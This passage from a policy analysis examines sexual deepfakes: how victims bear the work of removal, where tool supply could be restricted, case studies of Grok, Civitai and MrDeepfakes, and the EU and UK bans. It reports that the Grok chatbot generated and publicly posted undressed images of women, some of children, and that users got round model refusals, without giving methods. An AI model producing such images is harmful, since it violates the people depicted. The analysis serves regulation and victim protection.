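Asking for help can be dangerous in itself. Most platforms want identifying information before they remove a picture, which could expose a sex worker who uses another name. Many of the Bangladeshi women whom Sultana and colleagues interviewed thought that going to the law was risky or out of reach, and preferred to stay silent. In Britain, 244 of the 320 Helpline clients who said they had already gone to the police described a bad experience. (People whom the police helped may have had less need to call a helpline.)

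Many victims protect themselves by withdrawing. AlgorithmWatch describes the case of Annie, a sex worker from Poland whose ex-girlfriend sent fake nudes of them to their family. The pictures spread online, and the background of the original photos revealed where Annie lived. Annie had to move, spent months in unstable housing and was afraid to work. All the sex workers interviewed for the article lost income because they no longer dared to advertise as they had before.

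### When adaptation is part of the harm

The best figures on withdrawal come from a UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public roles in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Davies reports in *'Virtual rape'* that 41% had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out at work. A quarter reported anxiety or depression, and 13% had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

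The survey covered online abuse in general. Only 6% of the women (about 38) had been targets of deepfakes or manipulated images, while about 262 had censored themselves on social media. Deepfakes of the women themselves can therefore explain only a small part of the self-censorship. Fear of becoming a target may explain more, but these figures don't measure how much.

Posting less may help a journalist avoid further attacks. But the survey's researchers concluded that the attacks were often meant to silence women in public life, and a journalist who stops posting gives such an attacker what he wanted. Her readers also lose what she would have written.

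This makes it easy to misjudge whether adaptation is working. If half of the women in a country took down their photos and the number of deepfakes fell by a third, the crime figures would improve, even though millions of women would have given up part of their public lives. A fair evaluation would count what people stop doing as a loss, just as Anderljung and Hazell's formula counts the harmless edits that a filter blocks.

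Some precautions take little effort, and a woman may have her own good reasons to make an account private, but it is unfair to expect it of her. A quarter of the women in the survey who went to the police said that officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves from further harm. Julie's friends asked her what she had expected when she posted pictures of herself.

### Who should do the work?

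Victims have to do some of the work. A platform that allows nudity usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so she or someone acting for her has to report it. Someone else could do nearly everything after that first report.

| | What they mostly do now | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Search, report, prove who they are, check again, withdraw | Confirm once that they are in the picture and did not consent |
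| Platforms | Offer a form and delete reported pictures | Look for altered copies, share hashes and help pay for helplines |
| The state | Warn companies and prosecute a few offenders | Test compliance, fund counselling and train police |
| Offenders | Very little, unless someone catches them | Say where the pictures went, delete them and pay what they can |

Platforms can search for copies far more easily than victims can, because they already hold the files. Something like Britain's refund rule for scams could work here, with platforms required to pay the victim each time they let a known picture back online. The payment would have to be small enough for a volunteer-run forum to survive an honest mistake. Otherwise, the forum might ban all pictures of people.

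The state can also do its share of the work without spending much. England and Wales now have an online police reporting service that also explains how to preserve evidence and get pictures removed, so victims no longer have to gather this advice from several organisations. The service will help only if the officer who receives a victim's report takes it seriously.

Offenders could help trace the image as well as accept punishment. A boy who shared a picture knows which app he used and whom he sent it to, while his victim might spend weeks trying to find out. A school could ask him on the first day, and a court could consider his cooperation when it sentences him. He may lie, and his friends may already have passed the picture on, but with even an incomplete list, adults would know whose phones to check first.

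## What does restricting the tools achieve?

Restricting the tools would stop a boy from making the pictures, unless he finds another tool or a more skilled stranger makes them for him. If the pictures are never made, nobody has to trace them across his friends' phones. Companies and governments have restricted several kinds of tool since 2025, but hardly anyone has counted the pictures the same way before and after.

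### Where to cut the supply

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories. The table covers nine of them, leaving out the platforms where people share the pictures and the communities where they teach each other to make them.

| Point in the supply | Possible restriction | Findings that Ding and colleagues collect |
|---|---|---|
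| Training data | Filter out sexual images | Some models could produce sexual images of children even after filtering |
| Models | Train them to refuse | Users have made such pictures with both open-weight and closed models |
| Apps and websites | Close them or require safeguards | One model can sit behind several apps |
| Model hosts | Delete models tuned for abuse | Hosts carried almost 35,000 deepfake variants |
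| App stores | Remove the apps | Google's store had 55 and Apple's had 47 |
| Search engines | Drop the tools from results | Google, Yahoo and Bing all listed at least one in the first 20 results |
| Advertising | Refuse the advertisements | 34 tools drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023 |
| Web hosting and sign-in | End the service | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites |
| Payment | Refuse to process sales | The trade is worth more than $36 million |

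Restrictions near the top of the table affect everyone who uses a model, including people who would never misuse it. They are also hard to make permanent once a model's weights are public. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the developers of one open-weight video model say they filtered all inappropriate material out of its training data, but that users can still tune it to make sexual videos.

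Some restrictions target easy-to-use tools rather than the underlying models, making the tools harder to find, buy or run. They do little to stop experts, who don't need to buy a ready-made tool. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the big search engines to steer people away from these tools and payment companies to stop serving the sellers.

### Grok

The largest known case involved Grok, the general chatbot built into X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how Grok gained new picture-editing features in late December 2025. Users asked it to undress women in photos, and it posted the results publicly on X, so users didn't need a separate app, any skill or a place to share the pictures.

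Ding and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 6,700 images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour, with 23,000 of the 3 million showing children. The two estimates may not count the same things, and "sexualised" is a wider category than "nude" because some users asked only for a bikini.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok chatbot. Journalists soon found that non-subscribers could still reach the same model by other routes. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* cites a Politico report that X's measures did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant. NBC News reported in April that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

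There seems to be no published count of Grok's sexualised images after these limits took effect, so nobody can say how well they worked. Cui and colleagues offer limited evidence from an anonymous forum they studied from late January to early March 2026, where they saw only a few cases of people getting round the restrictions on general-purpose services. But most people who used Grok to make such images in December had probably never visited that forum.

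Researchers could repeat the original count of public posts on X to see whether fewer women have such pictures appear under their own posts. But the count would miss pictures that users now make in private, so it would probably overstate any fall in the total number made.

### App stores and advertising

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported on apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could show a woman undressed or in a bikini. The apps it found had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Apple and Google. The project counted any app that could make such images, so many of the downloads probably had nothing to do with abuse. Both companies removed dozens of apps after the press covered the findings.

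No one appears to have published download figures from after the removals. Removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones that already have it, and its developer can submit it again under a new name. Still, Apple and Google check apps before listing them, so they could keep most of these tools out without waiting for journalists to find them.

The evidence about promotion is slightly better. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) followed six online discussion groups from June to November 2025 and found 3,683 posts that mentioned a commercial nudification app. Two thirds contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. In October, the company behind the most-mentioned app changed its terms so it could end rewards and take back credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most that remained were complaints about lost credits.

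Some users moved to other apps, and the number of mentions only roughly indicates how many pictures people make. The company also acted for its own reasons. But if users promote these apps mainly to earn credits, platforms could remove much of the advertising by blocking referral links, which software can easily recognise.

### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models, including small add-on models that reproduce one person's face. In April 2025 it banned all content based on real people, and in May it removed the models that broke the rule. Users had already saved many of them. Ding and colleagues cite a report that users uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to another large host.

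People who knew where to look could still get the models easily. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 sexual models that forum users had shared, nearly all through a single archive site. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on refusing such models, because deleting them later achieves much less.

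Medeiros and colleagues also studied a long-running thread on the anonymous forum. People there mentioned models, guides and other resources more often in July and August 2025, which the researchers suggest is "possible displacement" from Civitai. The evidence is weak because their data start on 9 June, after Civitai had removed the models, and so don't include earlier mentions for comparison. The rise was also brief and came two months after the removal.

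In July 2025, one user complained that since Civitai's ban they had been unable to find models of two female celebrities. Someone with the right skills could make new ones, but this user was apparently unable or unwilling to.

Even removing every model tuned to a particular person would have protected mostly famous women. Such a model requires many photographs of that person, and 98.6% of the sexual ones that Cui and colleagues found depicted female celebrities. But about 56% of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes they collected in 41 days showed people who were not celebrities, according to a classifier that was right about 88% of the time. Newer tools can make such a picture from a single photo, so Civitai's ban does little to protect a schoolgirl.

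### MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, with over 650,000 users and a forum where they helped each other with the software. It closed in early May 2025 after a company permanently withdrew a critical service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for signs that the activity had moved by counting weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the House vote. They attributed any later rise above the mix to the closure and the law together.

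| Site and measure | Average weekly difference after the vote | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | Yes |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Site B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, newly active contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | Yes |
| Site B, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | No |
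| Anonymous forum, posts on its request board | +3,294 | Borderline |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mainly moved activity elsewhere. They are right that there was no sustained fall in activity on any of the three sites, but their claim that activity moved is doubtful, because other things may have caused much of the rise.

Site A began to diverge from its comparison in March, weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content contributed. The anonymous forum went offline for 11 days in April after an incident, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

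The rise also looks too large to have come only from former MrDeepfakes users. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. If all that activity had moved to Site A, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last year than on average, but probably not by enough to explain the rest.

Improvements in AI tools during 2025 are a likelier explanation for much of the growth. Better tools would increase deepfake posts without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison sections. A better comparison would be AI-generated pornography of invented characters, which benefits from the same improvements but isn't a target of the law.

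Researchers need to know how many pictures a closure stopped, and how many appeared elsewhere because of it, to tell displacement from a real fall. If a closure stops 100 pictures and causes 60 to appear elsewhere, it has prevented 40, even if the total is still rising for other reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured activity elsewhere but not what MrDeepfakes would have hosted if it had stayed open. They also counted posts rather than views. A woman whose fake moves from the most popular site to an obscure one may be better off, though only slightly if the new audience includes people she knows.

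### What friction can do

Closing one tool may still reduce abuse if the next is harder to use. On the thread Medeiros and colleagues studied, people made 26,523 requests for pictures or for help making them. Only 983 (3.7%) got a reply with a picture or a resource. Of the 17,702 requests to make a picture, 62 (0.4%) got such a reply.

These rates are probably too low. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, for ethical reasons, and counted only direct replies. On another board of the same forum, Cui and colleagues used face recognition to check whether a sexual picture of the requested person appeared anywhere in the thread. They found one for 22.6% of 16,876 requests, and think the true figure is higher because the software misses unclear faces. Even so, about three quarters of the requests seem to have gone unanswered.

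A few people supplied a disproportionate share of the sexual deepfakes on the board. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular providers who used a name and together posted about a fifth of the total. The busiest posted 780 in 41 days, and requests surged whenever that person opened a new thread.

All this supports restricting the easy tools even though experts keep theirs. People who can't make a picture themselves need an app or a helper, and the helpers leave most requests unanswered. If everyone who lost access to an app turned to that board and did no better than the people already there, about three quarters would get no picture. Some would never ask, because that means sending a classmate's photo to strangers. These people are the opportunists in Commey's model, whom a restriction holds back the longest.

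The Grok figures also suggest that a free, public, easy-to-use tool can add far more abuse than a small group of skilled people. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced over 270,000 sexualised images a day, and they found fewer than 600 sexual deepfakes a day on the request board, a gap of more than 400 to 1. The two counts use different definitions, and the board is only one of many sources of deepfakes.

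None of this proves that banning easy tools would work. Nudification apps were available throughout both studies, so many of the people asking for pictures could have used one. They may have wanted something free, or better than the apps could produce. People whose requests failed may also have got the picture elsewhere, which neither study would have recorded. And because one person can make many requests, the rates don't show what share of people failed to get a picture.

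People can also learn to overcome the friction that restrictions create. Of 172 named users who posted generated content on the thread, 71 had at first only talked or asked questions. Before posting their first picture, 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others. The keenest learners may have sought out the teachers, and fewer than 5% of posts came from named users. Still, the finding suggests that friction becomes less of an obstacle for people determined enough to ask for lessons. Platforms that remove instructions as well as pictures might slow this learning.

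A direct test would compare places with and without a ban. Researchers could ask students in Minnesota and neighbouring states each year whether they had tried to make a sexual deepfake and whether they had succeeded. If attempts stayed level but successes fell only in Minnesota, the likely reason would be that the ban had made deepfakes harder to make.

### The European Union's ban

Shutting down nudification apps one at a time leaves their competitors running, so the European Union has banned the whole class. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

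The EU ban covers AI systems that produce lifelike pictures or recordings of a recognisable person exposed or taking part in a sexual act, unless that person consents. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

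According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a provider breaks the law if it puts a system on the market for the purpose of making such pictures, or puts any system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban also applies to people who use a system to make the pictures.

The second route covers general image generators and chatbots. They remain legal if they have adequate technical safeguards, such as designs that block abusive requests or software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). If the safeguards fall short, the ban applies only to the part of the system that makes the forbidden pictures, according to Köver (2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

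Nobody yet knows exactly what "adequate" means. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The definition matters because OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people, but users can still get round the blocks, as Köver notes. Regulators could send each system the same set of test requests and set a maximum success rate. They would learn more from this than from checking whether a company has a filter.

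Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Each member state enforces the ban through its own market surveillance authority, and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Germany's authority has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban took effect, according to the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026).

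On the first day of the EU's ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that people could reach most of the biggest sites from at least two EU countries. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that only one site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The Greens say none of the tested sites had effective safeguards, while Mantzarlis says more cautiously that nobody can verify the safeguards.

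Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes herself, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras. Britain's early experience with breath tests showed that her warning is fair. But one day is too short to judge the ban. Nine sites stayed up even though providers had known since the summer that it was coming, which suggests that they don't expect anyone to enforce it soon.

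Under the rule on open-weight models, anyone who deliberately modifies one, such as by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result, which the law treats as a new system. This should work against a company that strips a model's safeguards and sells access to it, but it will do much less about an anonymous user who posts a modified model on a forum. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), written shortly before the ban took effect, calls for the law to deal with the misuse of open-weight models more fully.

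### The British ban

The United Kingdom has a new criminal offence of making or supplying a tool that generates fake intimate images.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the case | The system's purpose, or whether its safeguards are adequate | Whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for this purpose |
| General image tools | Banned unless they have adequate safeguards | Covered only if they meet the purpose test |
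| Modified open-weight models | Whoever modifies one is liable for it as a new system | Adapting something for this purpose is an offence |
| Who enforces it | Market surveillance authorities | Police and prosecutors |
| Penalty | A fine linked to turnover | A criminal conviction |

For a dedicated nudification app, the two bans have much the same effect. The British one may frighten an individual developer more, because closing his company lets him escape a fine but not a conviction.

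The EU and British laws differ most for a product like Grok. Under the EU's ban, a regulator could act against a general chatbot that undresses people on request simply because its safeguards were inadequate. British prosecutors would have to show that the company made or supplied the chatbot, or some part of it, for that purpose, which is much harder when most customers use it for something else. This is a serious gap, since Grok seems to have produced more of these pictures than any known nudification app. Other British laws on platforms and on creating sexual deepfakes may partly fill it.

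The British approach gives small developers more certainty. Someone who publishes a general image model in good faith can be fairly confident that they haven't committed the offence. Under the EU's ban, they have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate before anybody has settled what counts as adequate.

### Objections to restricting the tools

Before the EU passed its ban, AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors the use of AI, warned that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others would cripple open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The EU addresses this by shifting liability to whoever modifies a model. A university that releases a model with reasonable safeguards therefore shouldn't have to answer for a stranger who removes them.

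This answers most of the objection, but safety researchers may still have a problem, because they have to try to defeat safeguards to find out whether they work. Köver mentions only very narrow exceptions to the ban on systems that can make child abuse material, such as for law enforcement. Regulators could authorise named teams to run these tests under supervision. The results would also give regulators the evidence they need to decide which safeguards are adequate.

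Another objection is that restrictions can block lawful sexual expression. Adults may make erotic art, and a sex worker may want to edit pictures of herself. The EU's wording allows both, since it applies only to identifiable people who haven't consented. But a company can't tell from an uploaded photo whether the person in it consented. If checking is too expensive, the company may block all nudity rather than risk 7% of its turnover, and the sex worker would lose a legal tool.

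Companies could check consent by asking the user to take a live picture of herself and matching it to the uploaded photo. Some users would reasonably refuse to give an image company both their face and their nude photos. But there is little sign that dedicated nudification apps have a lawful trade to protect. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts mentioning such apps, and only one used the word "consent".

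Civitai's ban restricts legitimate users more than the EU's does. It applies to real people "in any context", living or dead, so it rules out political satire and portraits of historical figures as well as abuse. A narrower rule against sexual models would have allowed those uses, but it would have been easy to evade, because someone can combine a harmless-looking model of a woman's face with another model that draws nudes. Medeiros and colleagues support wider liability but warn regulators about this kind of overreach. They cite online age checks, which were meant to protect children and had much broader effects.

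The practical objection is that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based offshore, as Shultz and colleagues point out. A German regulator can fine a company with an office in Berlin, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore the fine. Similarly, after the United States passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months offshore sites had more advertisements and more visitors, according to research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

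Shultz and colleagues reply that app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register website names should have a duty to check whom they serve. Many of these companies have offices in Europe. In the audit of 85 nudification sites, 53 let users sign in with a Google account, and most relied on Amazon or Cloudflare. MrDeepfakes closed because it lost one such supplier. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps off their platforms.

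A site that loses its suppliers can look for others. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies dropped it, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say earlier attempts to cut off a site's income had limited effects. But a 13-year-old is much less likely to have cryptocurrency than a phone that can pay through an app store. Cutting off the ordinary ways to pay could therefore deter the youngest users even if the site survives.

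Visitor figures could soon show whether the ban works. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. If visits from the EU fall over the next few months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect. Analysts would also have to count visits to new sites and allow for people who use software to hide which country they are in.
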